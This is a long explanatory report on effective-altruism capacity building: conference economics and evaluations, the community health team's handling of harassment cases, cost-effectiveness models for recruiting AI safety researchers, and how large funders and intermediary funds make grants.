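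Commenters on CEA's 2023 costs debated whether large conferences are worth the money. One noted that $2,000, roughly the cost of one attendee, would hire a London pub for an evening for about 100 people, and argued that each would surely get more than 1 per cent of the benefit of attending the conference. Another replied that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of attendance. A hundred people can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. A third noted that nobody can hold more meetings than there are half-hour slots in the day. Doubling the crowd therefore gives each person more choice but not more meetings. A large conference is worth its price only if the best person to meet among 1,600 is much more useful than the best among 100. That may well be true for someone who needs one of the few experts on a narrow subject, but it is much less likely for a student who needs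 general encouragement.

Online conferences are even cheaper. CEA's events staff found that these conferences produced about half as many connections per person, but acknowledged that they might run only online events if connections per dollar were all that mattered. The staff suspected that people rarely make big career changes after an online event.

### What attendees report

After each conference, CEA asks attendees how likely they are to recommend EA Global to a friend or colleague with similar interests. The average in London in 2025 was 9.07 out of 10, the highest CEA had recorded. A third of attendees (523 people) responded, and people who enjoyed the conference are more likely to respond. CEA has also asked how many new connections attendees made, defining a connection as someone they would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. This is a reasonable measure of ties, but attendees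 may be too optimistic at the end of a conference, so in one comparison of events CEA asked again some months later.

The most careful public test is *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, which compared people who attended the 2023 Australian EAGx conference with people on the Australian movement's mailing list who didn't. It surveyed both groups before the event and six months afterwards, and found no significant effect on attitudes or behaviour, such as donating, reading about effective altruism or making friends in the movement.

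The result is weak evidence that the conference did nothing. A commenter calculated that with about 40 people in each group, the survey had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size it appeared to find. It would have needed about 200 in each group to reach the usual standard of 80 per cent. The attendees also had more friends in the movement to begin with, so the groups weren't well matched.

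CEA's events staff welcomed the study but said they were mainly trying to help people find jobs and collaborators, and that much of the value probably came from a few cases. One commenter, for example, had been donating half their income, volunteering and helping to run a local group three years earlier, and could hardly have become more involved. Conversations with others in the movement then helped prompt a move to biosecurity, which the commenter considered much more valuable than the donations. A survey of reading habits and event attendance would not have detected this change.

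Even if a conference greatly changes only a few lives, its effects can still be tested. Organisers could approve more applicants than they had places for and choose attendees by lottery. A commenter warned that this could shut out speakers and volunteers, and one of the study's authors also thought it too costly. The author suggested instead following up people who were accepted at any conference but didn't attend, and pooling results from several years. Those people may have less money or free time than attendees, but they make a better comparison than people on a mailing list.

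### The forums

People can exchange ideas without meeting on the EA Forum, which CEA runs, and on LessWrong, an older site about human reasoning and AI. In 2025 about 11,400 people logged in to the EA Forum. About 1,800 of them read at least 20 posts and wrote a post or comment, so most users mainly read. On both sites readers vote on posts and comments, and votes from people with a good record on the site count for more. This pushes poor work down the page but also gives established members more say over what newcomers see.

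People use the forums to report failures as well as to share ideas. The Australian survey appeared on the EA Forum, where CEA staff, critics and former attendees replied to it. People have also published severe criticism of CEA there. An academic journal would have reviewed the survey more thoroughly, but publication would have taken months and might not have drawn a response from the people who ran the conferences.

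### Offices, venues and residences

Shared buildings create ties through repeated contact. Trajan House in Oxford, which CEA took over in August 2025, provides offices for people working on effective altruism projects. According to Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, CEA spent $21.8 million on operations that year, or $20.5 million without Trajan House and EA Funds, a group of grant-making funds that joined CEA in July. So the two together cost about $1.3 million for roughly half a year.

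Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley, is a venue for conferences, workshops and longer stays. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the venue, LessWrong and a platform for allocating grants. An organiser who rents such a place gets bedrooms and many small meeting spaces on one site, so conversations can continue after the last session.

The EA Hotel in Blackpool began in 2018, when Greg Colbourn, who had made money from cryptocurrency, bought a 17-room hotel there for £130,000, about a fifteenth of what EA Global in London cost in 2023. The hotel, now a registered charity called the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, gives people a stipend and free or subsidised rooms and meals while they study or work on charitable projects. Cheap housing gives newcomers time to try research without winning a fellowship, though Blackpool is far from the employers and senior researchers of London, Oxford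 and Berkeley.

Living in such a place also concentrates power over tenants, who may depend on the same few people for a room, a reference and most of their social life. Tenants who fall out with those people can lose a great deal at once.

### The community health team

CEA's community health team deals with the harm that can follow. It takes reports of bad behaviour, helps people in conflict and advises organisers about individuals. Every EA Global and EAGx conference has at least one contact person for personal problems, and the rules forbid unwanted sexual attention and using the event app to arrange romantic meetings. One of the team's managers, commenting on *Notes on an investigation*, agreed that its members "aren't the EA police" but said they regularly use their influence as advisers. CEA can also refuse people entry to its conferences, which is a serious penalty because so many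 people in the community find work by meeting each other.

The team's duties conflict. As hosts, its members want a full and cheerful conference. As confidential advisers, they have to keep what people tell them private, but as investigators they need to question the accused and look for other witnesses, which may reveal who complained. The work is even harder when the accused has authority over the organisation that employs the investigator.

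Owen Cotton-Barratt, a board member of Effective Ventures UK, resigned in February 2023 after *TIME* published an allegation of misconduct against an unnamed influential figure in effective altruism. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, was then the legal home of CEA and several other projects. The British board, including Zabel, Beckstead and McCauley, announced an outside investigation into his behaviour and the team's response. It also said he had given up his role at Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, and was no longer helping to organise a summit on existential risk.

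In January 2024, Effective Ventures' boards published their conclusions in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills had interviewed Cotton-Barratt, members of the team and several women. The boards found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, and in at least one case had kept trying to make contact after being asked to stop. They barred him from Effective Ventures' activities for two years from his resignation. He said he was confused by the finding about repeated contact, but called the overall impression "broadly accurate" and said his actions had been wrong and harmful.

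The boards also criticised the team, which had received several reports about him. Julia Wise, who handled them, was his friend, and there was no formal way to pass the case to a colleague. The boards had no clear evidence that she had favoured him. But there was no clear policy on when to tell the boards, few people checked her decisions, and her manager had only partial information. The team had not tried hard enough to get more details from at least one of the women. Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate before some of the later incidents, but she alerted the full boards only after the *TIME* article.

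The case shows how overlapping roles can stop information from reaching the right people. Wise had told the philosopher Toby Ord something about the behaviour, but she told him in his capacity as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute. Ord was also on the board at the time, so one member knew something about the case but the board as a whole did not. Wise later wrote that she hadn't properly thought through Cotton-Barratt's role on the board.

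The boards judged that the team's mistakes were unintentional and decided not to dismiss or suspend anyone. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was too lenient. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the law firm's report. The people interviewed had no chance to respond to it directly, although Cotton-Barratt and the team saw a draft of the public statement. The boards withheld details to protect witnesses, which is a good reason, but they were also judging a former board member and their own staff.

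Wise apologised and wrote that she should have asked the women for permission to consult a colleague. She described several changes. In one difficult case, two caseworkers had written separate proposals before comparing them. The team was also working on a way to get independent opinions on complaints about people with power over the team. Both changes would have helped in 2021 or 2022, but independent opinions matter more, because two colleagues can share a loyalty to their employer.

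A later case exposed a different weakness, in how CEA handled a complaint from its own staff. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026), a former member of CEA's events staff, describes how a colleague circulated a document containing sexual and other private information about her in late 2024. At least 11 people at an organisation of about 50 eventually had access, including the chief executive. She contacted the community health team, but as she understood it, CEA told the team to stay out of a personnel matter. No one took protective action for about nine months.

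After Fran made a formal complaint, an outside lawyer concluded that she had been harassed. She resigned because she considered CEA's response inadequate, and appealed to the board. A second investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British equality law, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised it as harassment and ignored it. Robinson apologised, the colleague left and CEA hired an experienced personnel manager.

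Keeping the team out avoided the conflict of interest that had damaged the earlier case, but nobody independent took its place. An outside caseworker with the power to open an inquiry would probably have helped in both cases. Such a person would know less about who has informal influence over whom, though, and would need time to win the trust of people who might complain.

Some members ask whether harassment is worse in effective altruism than elsewhere. In *EA sexual harassment*, one member argues that special suspicion of the movement would be unreasonable if its rate of harassment were below normal. That is fair, but most people who are harassed never report it, so complaints are a poor guide to the rate. A low rate also would not excuse the mishandling of complaints.

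### Pressure, deference and insularity

Student groups are also criticised for recruiting people who are choosing a career and may be looking for friends, so a member who comes to doubt the ideas may risk losing a social circle. CEA could make this worse by counting "highly engaged" members at the groups it supports, which gives an organiser who wants good figures a reason to pressure a hesitant student. People can feel pressured at conferences too. Robinson and Howie report that at EA Global in New York in 2025, 41 people pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities and 37 made a trial pledge, together 8 per cent of attendees. A busy weekend among enthusiasts is a poor time to make a commitment meant to last for decades, though a trial pledge lets people find out first whether they can afford it.

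Li and colleagues say that CEA puts real-world impact above its numerical targets and doesn't dilute ideas or overstretch mentors to raise participation. They also count bad experiences among newcomers as a risk of growth. A survey of students who left their groups, unlike a count of those who stayed, would show how common such experiences are. In the movement's own 2019 survey, 42 per cent of respondents said they had changed their main cause after getting involved, though relatively few had changed their career or behaviour. Those who changed cause may have heard good arguments, or they may have adopted their new friends' opinions.

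Deference is partly unavoidable because newcomers can't check most claims about AI or engineered pandemics. It becomes dangerous when people also defer about conduct. Wise wrote that her team had relied too much on individual judgement. Fran recalls senior colleagues who seemed unwilling to contradict CEA's leaders or lawyers on her behalf. In the movement's defence, EA Global accepts applicants who disagree with its usual priorities if they explain why, and the EA Forum gives critics a large audience. But contradicting one's own manager is much riskier than disagreeing with a famous philosopher online.

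Critics who call the movement insular have often focused on admissions. Constance Li (2022), in *Case Study of EA Global Rejection + Criticisms/Solutions*, wrote that she had devoted much of her life to the movement's principles since 2010 but kept being turned down, which made her feel pushed out. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* replied that many dedicated people, including those who work in ordinary jobs and donate, aren't the main audience for EA Global. It pointed to EAGx, which had broader standards and served about twice as many people. That reply is weaker now, since EAGx events had 3,238 attendees in 2025, only a tenth more than EA Global.

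Hiring can narrow the community further. Robinson and Howie say that CEA struggled to recruit communications staff partly because few people have the skills, know the movement well enough and share its values. An employer who asks for all three will mostly interview people who already know each other. Easier admission for experienced professionals should help if organisations then hire some of them.

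Friendship at work is harder to regulate, because community building is partly meant to create trust between people who know each other well. Fran rejects the idea that openness has to bring harassment with it. She writes that her own team was very open with one another and that she knew of no harassment within it. After the findings about Cotton-Barratt, one commenter wrote that Cotton-Barratt's advice had once helped them out of a manipulative situation, and that excluding him earlier would have left them more vulnerable. Another asked how the women who had complained would feel reading such praise. Rules on conflicts of interest can stop people from deciding a friend's grant, job application or complaint. They help less when a guest can't easily avoid a host who is making unwelcome advances, as the boards found had happened to a woman staying at Cotton-Barratt's house.

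## Does capacity building multiply direct work?

The main argument for capacity building is that it multiplies direct work. Asya Bergal gives the example of a researcher who takes a little time away from research to persuade an equally talented friend to take up research for life. If the friend agrees, and would not have done so otherwise, the researcher's lifetime impact nearly doubles.

For a donor choosing between a training programme and a research institute, the argument needs five premises:

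1. Skilled people are scarce, so money alone can't buy much more direct work.
2. Programmes bring in people who would not otherwise have come, or bring them in sooner.
3. Those people go on to do valuable work.
4. Adding them costs less than buying the same amount of work directly.
5. The work arrives in time to reduce the risk.

All five have to hold at once.

The first premise is true of some jobs and doubtful for others. Coefficient Giving expects its catastrophic-risk teams to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026 and writes that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". But it is describing its own shortage of grantmakers, who each handle more than $10 million a year on average. A contributor to *tilmanr's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that the bottleneck is paid positions, which fits the surplus of junior researchers described earlier. In *Why I'm excited about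 AI safety talent development initiatives*, Julian Hazell (2025), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, calls the return on these programmes surprisingly high. In about a year, he had heard of at least four surges in applications to AI safety fellowships. Such surges let programmes choose from better applicants, but they also suggest that many people now find the field without much help.

### What an added worker costs

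Suppose a programme costs $600,000 and has 30 participants, 12 of whom later work in the field. That is $50,000 for each graduate who works in the field. But the programme deserves credit only for its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

cost per added worker = total cost ÷ (graduates in the field × share who would not have come otherwise)

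If a quarter of the 12 would not have come otherwise, the programme added three workers at $200,000 each. If only a twentieth would not have come, it added 0.6 of a worker, or $1 million per worker. The placement rate is 40 per cent in both cases, so a donor can't use it to work out the cost of each added worker.

Either sum covers only recruitment, and the new worker's salary is extra. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year and stays for five years, recruitment at $200,000 raises the total cost of their work by a fifth, and recruitment at $1 million doubles it. A funder that could already hire an equally good person at the same salary would waste the money it spent on recruitment. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the first.

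A programme can add more work by bringing people in sooner than by bringing in new people. In the pessimistic case, it adds 0.6 of a worker, or three years of work over five years. If it also brought in the other 11.4 people six months early, they would contribute another 5.7 years, and the cost of each extra year would fall from $200,000 to about $69,000. Ryan Kidd defends MATS on these grounds, saying that it exists mainly to speed people up.

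The calculation changes again if the danger may come soon. Work has no value if it comes after a catastrophe, or after other people have made the decisive choices about advanced AI. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that one of these happens, a year of work that starts a year from now is worth 80 per cent of the same work started today, and one that starts in two years is worth 64 per cent. The table shows the recruitment cost per year of work, with later work discounted in this way, for someone who costs $200,000 to recruit and then works for five years.

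| Delay before useful work begins | No discount | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $59,000 | $103,000 |
| Two years | $40,000 | $93,000 | $413,000 |
| Five years | $40,000 | $182,000 | $3.3 million |

Discounting also applies to the later work of an experienced researcher hired today, but that researcher starts immediately. Discounting therefore greatly weakens the case for a summer school for 16-year-olds but has little effect on the case for a three-month fellowship for working engineers.

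### What people say influenced them

Nobody can observe what a graduate would have done without a programme, so funders mostly ask graduates themselves. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 200 people between September and November 2020. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation only. Staff and their advisers mostly invited people they knew and expected to do unusually valuable work, chiefly on protecting the long-term future. No question had more than 217 answers, and most of the influences respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018.

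Respondents named what had most increased the good they expected to do. Among 34 items listed in the survey, organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, books and other writing 20 to 30 per cent, and local groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 per cent. When another question let people credit individuals who had advised or introduced them, individuals received about 30 per cent and organisations about 40. The gap in impact between the top few efforts and the rest was much smaller than the factor of over a hundred that staff had thought plausible. However, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of all credit given to groups. These percentages are shares of whatever effect there was and don't measure its size.

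The funder ran a similar survey in 2023, asking 329 respondents to name the four most important influences on their careers without giving them a list. According to Bergal, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first with 82 mentions, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 and the EA Global and EAGx conferences with 38. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, had 37. Only six people named MATS, but the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new.

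Bergal points out that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and that people answering a funder's survey may think first of what it funds. Even so, respondents could have named a parent or a professor, and some gave answers such as "my partner". The result is good evidence that the programmes mattered to these people, but much weaker evidence that they would be doing something else without the programmes. Hazell told Bergal that a grant and a GovAI fellowship had been very important to his career, but that he would probably have got into AI governance eventually. Catherine Brewer guessed that having people around her in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner.

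80,000 Hours asks the people it advises whether their plans have changed, and *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* reports that 76 per cent said they had changed their career plans to something with more impact. Fewer may have changed jobs, since that is harder than changing plans, and there is no comparison group to show how many would have changed their plans without the advice.

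### Guesses, shared credit and missing people

Participants who estimate a programme's effect on their careers have to guess what they would have done without it. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before spending a year on AI safety internships. A call with 80,000 Hours had earlier put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought to approach. The call may have been decisive, or he might have written to them a few months later without it. Participants will probably overstate the effect of a programme they are grateful to, and will leave out early conversations they have forgotten.

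Programmes that make the estimate themselves face the same problem. Impact Academy, which trains students and young professionals, gives an imaginary example in its *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* (2023). Staff score a participant called Alice at 2 before the programme, because she is unlikely to choose a high-priority career, and at 10 afterwards, because she is applying for jobs in one. They guess that the programme caused 10 per cent of this 8-point change, which gives 0.8 points. With the same scores, a guess of 50 per cent, the share they estimated for their most successful real participants, would give 4 points.

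Shared credit can hide the true cost of a recruit. Suppose a researcher would have dropped out if any one of three things had been missing: a student group that spent $20,000 on them, a careers call that cost $5,000 and a fellowship that cost $175,000. Adding this researcher cost $200,000, but the student group could report a cost of $20,000. Programmes can also get too little credit. If either of two fellowships would have been enough, neither made a difference by itself, but closing both would lose the researcher.

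A funder deciding whether to close one programme should therefore ask what would be lost if it closed and the others continued. To judge all the programmes together, the funder should add up their costs and count each person once. Sam Holton, who worked on the outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, sees MATS as the next step for many of the camp's participants. He concludes that the costs per researcher of the two programmes can't be cleanly compared, because the programmes complement each other.

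Surveys of people in the field also leave out those who left or never joined. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey was mainly "data about success stories" and would miss anyone the movement had put off entirely. A student group that recruited five people and put off five others would look as good in such a survey as one that recruited five and put off nobody.

### Comparisons with people who missed out

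There appears to be no published randomised trial of a programme that brings people into work on catastrophic risks. The nearest experiments come from animal advocacy, where Animal Advocacy Careers (2021) tested a one-hour careers call and a nine-week online course in two preregistered trials. In each trial, it invited a randomly chosen half of the applicants to take part and turned down the rest. Of the 134 applicants for the call, 62 received one. Of the 321 applicants for the course, 161 received an invitation and only 42 finished everything.

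Six months after applying, the share of people reporting a new role that they thought would help animals was about ten percentage points higher among those invited to a call than in the control group. The share reporting a substantial change in their long-term career plans was about ten points higher among those invited to the course than in the control group. Neither service had much effect on attitudes. The call may have worked slightly better per person, but the course cost about 30 per cent as much per applicant.

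More people in the control groups failed to answer the final survey, so the remaining groups were no longer properly comparable. The research institute Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. A check of applicants' jobs on LinkedIn didn't depend on survey answers and also had promising results, but it took place at most 13 months after they applied and relied on subjective ratings. The trials are weak evidence of a modest effect, though they strongly suggest that small charities can run such experiments.

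Other evaluations have used rejected applicants for comparison. Impact Academy followed the 21 people who completed Future Academy, a six-month programme with four residential weekends, coaching and a project. It also surveyed the 30 best applicants it had turned down, excluding those already heavily involved in effective altruism, and 14 replied. Among fellows, 92 per cent said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, as did 71 per cent of the rejected applicants who replied. Most people who apply to such a programme may be about to change direction anyway. This comparison makes the 76 per cent that 80,000 Hours reports look less impressive, although its clients are different people.

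If Future Academy caused the whole gap of 21 percentage points, it changed the plans of four or five fellows. It cost $229,726, or roughly $50,000 per changed plan. The true effect could be smaller, because the organisers had judged the fellows to be stronger candidates, or larger, because the rejected applicants who replied may have been unusually keen. Three fellows also said they were less inclined to get involved because one organiser had been difficult, for example by pushing effective altruism too hard.

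Leaf, a British charity that encourages talented teenagers to think about how to do good, ran a larger comparison. Its residential Changemakers Fellowship in 2023 drew 755 applicants. Three months later, Leaf's director and an outside researcher compared the applicants it accepted with those it narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024) reports some evidence of positive changes, but less than the director had hoped for given the cost. He stopped planning residential programmes and moved to online courses, which cost about £250 for each student who completed one at the highest level. Leaf published no effect sizes, but few organisations have changed their plans so clearly because of a comparison group.

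A similar study of MATS would have to account for repeat applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26 per cent of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Some people who narrowly miss one cohort will join a later one. If the study counted them as untreated, it would underestimate the programme's effect on who enters the field, though it could still measure how much sooner the successful applicants entered it.

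### What the published models assume

Cost-effectiveness models try to cover the whole chain from a programme to finished research. Probably the most detailed for AI safety is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. The topic has to be as relevant as adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. For each participant, the model calculates:

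research years = role × ability × the career total of (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

A scientist's role counts as 1, a professor's as 10, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as 0.1. The benefit is the difference between the totals with and without the programme. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme gives each of ten undergraduates a 2 per cent chance of a 58-year research career on a relevant topic. That is 1.16 research years each, or 58 for every $1 million. The full model adds the other factors and gives these results:

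| Use of the money | Total cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Online-era summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
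| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Only the stipends beat hiring a scientist, though the student group also beat funding a doctoral student. The model therefore supports the fourth premise only for some programmes. The comparison also depends heavily on assumptions about the scientist, whom the modellers rated ten times as able as an average researcher. They also assumed the money would move the scientist from work irrelevant to safety to research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model), which they rated ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the scientist were only five times as able as average, direct funding would yield 85 research years per $1 million, and the student group would comfortably beat it.

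The model discounts research by 20 per cent a year, on the grounds that early work in a young field has more influence on its direction. This discount, together with allowances for changing productivity and for people leaving AI, cuts the student group's return from 2,800 research years per $1 million to 140, and the Atlas Fellowship's from 340 to 4.7. The student group's return falls by a smaller proportion because some of its members are already doctoral students. The group ranks first of the four programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

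The modellers call their inputs "first-pass guesses" and had not discussed the figures for Atlas with its main organisers. The model also leaves out Atlas's aims beyond AI safety. In the model's favour, the Center for AI Safety gave its own summer course a poor rating. The Center has also modelled a prize, a social event and a workshop for machine-learning professionals, and found that they compared favourably with funding researchers directly.

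Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* used a simpler method and estimated that the camp cost about $30,000 per new researcher. Discussing this estimate, one of the assessors supposed that each researcher would contribute ten discounted research years. That gives 333 discounted research years per $1 million, about the same as the undergraduate stipends. If each contributed five, the figure would be 167, slightly worse than hiring the scientist. The assessor noted that the result depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives.

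### Recruiting recruiters

Bergal, whose team funds capacity building, argues that many people now joining research and policy organisations would have more impact if they founded capacity-building organisations or joined them early. Her argument raises the worry that a movement that believed capacity building could multiply impact without limit would only train people to train others, leaving nobody to do the research. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

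Her claim is about the next few people, though, and doesn't imply that everyone should recruit. If an organiser adds one direct worker for every four years of effort, a year of organising takes a year away from direct work and adds a quarter of a worker, so it breaks even only if at least four years of useful work remain. An organiser who adds one worker a year can sensibly continue until one year remains. The point at which recruiting should stop therefore depends on the same unknown counterfactual as the cost of an added worker.

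Bergal acknowledges that direct work can also attract people, by showing that there is something important to do. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, told her that the two kinds of work complement each other and that researchers should spend more time on capacity building. His colleague Buck Shlegeris didn't know how many researchers could found a good capacity-building organisation, but thought that those who could should seriously consider it. Part-time help from researchers is probably the safest way to expand capacity building, since they keep doing the work they are recruiting for.

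### Short timelines

Many people in AI safety expect AI systems that could cause a catastrophe to arrive within a few years, so capacity building may produce useful work too late. Bergal replied to this objection in the comments on her post, saying that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. She conceded that the objection has some force against programmes for school pupils, though another commenter said that pupils also sometimes take less than a year.

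The careers in her own post developed at very different speeds. Max Nadeau went to a retreat in 2022, where someone offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine-learning bootcamp. He had three weeks to learn the material, and the job led to an internship at Redwood. Marius Hobbhahn received a book about AI risk in 2015 and founded Apollo Research about eight years later. The average could be much longer than a year even if the delay is "often under a year", and programmes could easily publish it. Until they do, short timelines are a reason to favour people who already have most of the skills they need.

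Another commenter expected AI safety to receive far more money soon, partly from donors at Anthropic, and argued that good people and projects would then be the main constraint. That would strengthen the first premise and give a reason to start programmes early, because they take time to set up. The argument doesn't support a programme whose graduates will be ready too late to use the money.

### What recruits would otherwise have done

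Recruiting people into catastrophic-risk work takes them away from whatever else they would have done. One commenter had met dozens of people in other worthwhile work who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. A defender of capacity building replied that the field also needs managers, recruiters and communications staff. The same person said that Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, had worded some of its decision emails to encourage people to consider other work if they were better suited to it. Another person said they knew two doctors with public-health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk.

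The success of two doctors doesn't settle the matter, because the calculation should include the loss to public health. If a recruit's old job did 40 per cent as much good as the new one, and nobody replaced them, a $200,000 recruit costs about $333,000 for each full worker's worth of benefit. The Center for AI Safety's model leaves this loss out because it counts only technical safety research, so someone who leaves malaria research for AI safety appears to have given up nothing. The omission matters little for a student who would have gone into finance, but it could easily reverse the result for an experienced biosecurity researcher whom an AI programme persuades to switch.

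Some recruits may also make the danger worse. One commenter suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in catastrophic risks. If so, the harm from speeding up AI could outweigh everything else those efforts achieved. Bergal answered that anyone who blames capacity building for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement to make AI safe. She thinks that without that movement, the world would have faced the same dangers slightly later and with less understanding. Nobody can test either account of the past. Her case is stronger for future recruits, because AI companies now attract so much money and talent from elsewhere that a few extra people will speed them up much less than the founders did.

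A commenter from MATS said that about eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. That puts about one in nine of those alumni in capabilities, compared with 1.4 per cent in MATS's 2024 survey. The commenter thought that one new safety researcher could offset ten to a hundred new capabilities researchers, because so few people work on safety. If both estimates are right, MATS does far more good than harm, unless much of its alumni's safety work also speeds up AI.

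### AI systems that do research

A programme that trains researchers is a poor investment if AI systems can soon do their work. One commenter guessed that half of the people who start seriously on AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as the best AI systems. The commenter would already give less priority to programmes for beginners. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that people do more good by helping others understand the stakes or by using AI to help countries and companies coordinate. The first commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but warned that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors, and that AI agents might even take over the job of managing other agents.

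If AI systems can replace junior researchers, people with those skills are no longer scarce. A donor with $600,000 then has to compare the training programme with paying another salary and with buying AI systems for an experienced researcher to direct. Yet the people who direct those systems may become more valuable, because a single good decision about what to investigate would guide far more work. That favours training people to choose research questions, check results and make decisions in government. It is a much weaker argument for teaching beginners to run routine experiments, unless they can only acquire that judgement by running them.

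## Grant-making by large funders and intermediaries

Nearly all the programmes, conferences and offices described so far depend on grants. Many of these grants come from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It funds some organisations directly and others through intermediaries, which make smaller and more unusual grants that its own staff don't have time to assess.

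### Coefficient Giving's own grants

Eli Rose directs Coefficient Giving's team for global catastrophic risks capacity building. The team belongs to a fund that supports work outside the organisation's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. Coefficient Giving reports that this fund has made more than 250 grants worth more than $400 million, or an average of about $1.6 million.

Anyone building capacity for AI work can apply through the standing call described earlier, and students and professionals can apply for support while they change career. Grant-making staff also approach organisations themselves or renew support for ones they already fund. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* recorded two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, after an earlier one in September 2022. Most of this money paid for the LessWrong site and new projects,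 but $370,000 was an "exit grant", a last payment for work the funder had decided to stop supporting.

An open call depends on somebody having an idea and applying. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, instead starts from critical problems "that no one owns" and looks for people to work on them. This is a sensible response to the shortage of founders, but it works best for gaps the funder can already see. Lowe Lundin, who runs a new fund for small AI projects at EA Funds, argues that open applications bring in projects no funder would have thought to request.

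### Why a large funder delegates

A grant of $20,000 needs many of the same checks as a grant of $2 million. Somebody has to read the proposal, call references and make sure the payment is legal. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker can give away $10 million a year in six or seven grants of $1.6 million. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026 for just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. A grantmaker who gave away $10 million a year in grants of that size would make more than 230 of them and have less than nine working hours for each.

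Open Philanthropy sometimes makes small grants. It lists $27,555 for Princeton University to develop a course on existential risk and $36,561 for an online course on effective altruism at the University of Queensland. It also lists $4,929,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund to regrant to projects that build the effective altruism movement, such as local groups. That single grant therefore paid for many smaller ones, perhaps 115 if the fund's grants were as small as the Long-Term Future Fund's.

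Intermediaries may also know applicants better than large funders do. A researcher who has supervised a student for three months can judge that student's $10,000 proposal faster than a programme officer who has never met them. Small grants also produce candidates for large ones. Lundin points out that an established organisation can use a large grant only because somebody paid for its pilot, and that whether a pilot happens often depends on a first $25,000.

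Another reason to delegate is to get a second opinion. In 2023, EA Funds hoped that more independence from Open Philanthropy would bring in different perspectives, make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on one funder, and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The two organisations had been poorly separated until then. The chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund had both joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and EA Funds announced that they would step down as chairs. Open Philanthropy had also supplied about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. Its grant to the Infrastructure Fund paid for extra hours and knowledge of small projects, but the second opinion it received was only partly independent.

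Coefficient Giving now also pays people to set up new intermediaries, though so far mainly in global health. *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) offers $200,000 to $10 million to each new fund, and $10 million to $50 million or more to each fund that is ready to expand. Applicants need a plausible way to attract and spend over $100 million from other donors, because Coefficient Giving expects billions in new philanthropic money and doubts that enough people are ready to allocate it.

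### Committee funds

In a committee fund, donors give to a common pot and a small group of managers decides which applicants get the money. EA Funds runs several, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund. These two funds used to accept applications only in set rounds, but later began accepting them all year, for grants from $1,000 to $500,000 or more. EA Funds also asked for suggestions of whom to fund and allowed anonymous grants.

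*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes how the fund's managers chose grants. They voted independently, then discussed the applications until they agreed on an allocation. Independent votes reduce the risk that everyone follows whoever speaks first. CEA, the fund's legal home, checked each recommendation against its charitable purposes before paying.

A committee can grant only what donors have given, and that amount varies. During the 2019 round, an unexpected gift of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was so unsure of its income that it put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants it considered good enough to make. To help the fund through the separation, Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

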